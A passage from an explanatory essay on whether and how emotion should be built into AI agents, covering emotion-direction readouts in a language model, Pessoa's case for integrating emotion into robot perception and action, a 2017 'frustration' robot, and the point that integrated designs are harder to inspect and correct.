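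It is also unclear whether emotion is what matters. The 27 categories include confusion, curiosity and realization, which involve thinking at least as much as feeling. The readings are rough, too. On online comments labeled by people, the directions picked a correct emotion 37.2% of the time, compared with 8.2% for guessing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other information learned from the model's activations might work as well. A description such as "you have not checked the door" would presumably have worked better than "nervous".

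The study added a readout of emotion directions that were already in the model, and a sentence telling the model the result. This doesn't build a feeling into an agent, because the directions are mixed in with everything else the model represents and would still be there if the readout were removed. Neither value nor feeling has a separate part here, since the goal comes from the task and the model makes the choice. A person uses her feeling in a similar way when a friend remarks that she seems nervous and she then checks the stove, though most people don't need a friend to point the feeling out.

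### Emotion all the way through

Pessoa, of the University of Maryland, has applied his view of the brain to robots in a series of papers since 2017. He argues that emotion and motivation should be part of a robot's perception, planning and action, so that the significance of things affects all of its computations. Earlier researchers had proposed adding emotional components to help robots communicate better with people or act with more urgency, which Pessoa argues doesn't go far enough. He predicts that nobody will build a sophisticated AI out of separate cognitive and emotional modules.

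He and the roboticist Marwen Belkaid reviewed research on artificial emotion in 2020 and concluded that existing models made too little use of what neuroscientists had learned about natural emotion. Belkaid had already come closer to what they wanted in a 2017 experiment with Nicolas Cuperlier and Philippe Gaussier, in which a robot searched for objects by sight and monitored how well it was doing. Poor progress produced a state the three researchers called frustration, which changed where the robot directed its attention. The robot performed better with this mechanism and was less likely to get stuck looking at the same things.

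If Pessoa's prediction is about separate sources of value, AlphaZero is some evidence against it. DeepMind's game-playing program had a fixed reward for winning, and nobody integrated emotion into its search, yet it became far better at chess than any person. If the prediction is about feeling and thinking, language models fit it rather well. Their developers didn't design an emotional module or a cognitive one, and steering Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors also affected its planning. This shows that a capable system can turn out this way, but not that it has to.

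Integration also makes an AI system harder to inspect and correct, a concern that doesn't arise for brains. An inspector can read LeCun's intrinsic cost or check Arkin's guilt variable against its thresholds. If significance is spread through every computation, an inspector has no single place to look for a mistake, and the work on fine-tuned language models shows how hard such a mistake can be to remove.

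Pessoa's argument applies most strongly to designs that keep a feeling in a separate module and use it only when the agent makes a decision. It applies much less to a fixed set point or guardrail that influences everything the agent does, and he and Byrnes could both accept an agent built that way. Even with Belkaid's robot, whose frustration changed how it searched, the researchers had decided what it should look for.
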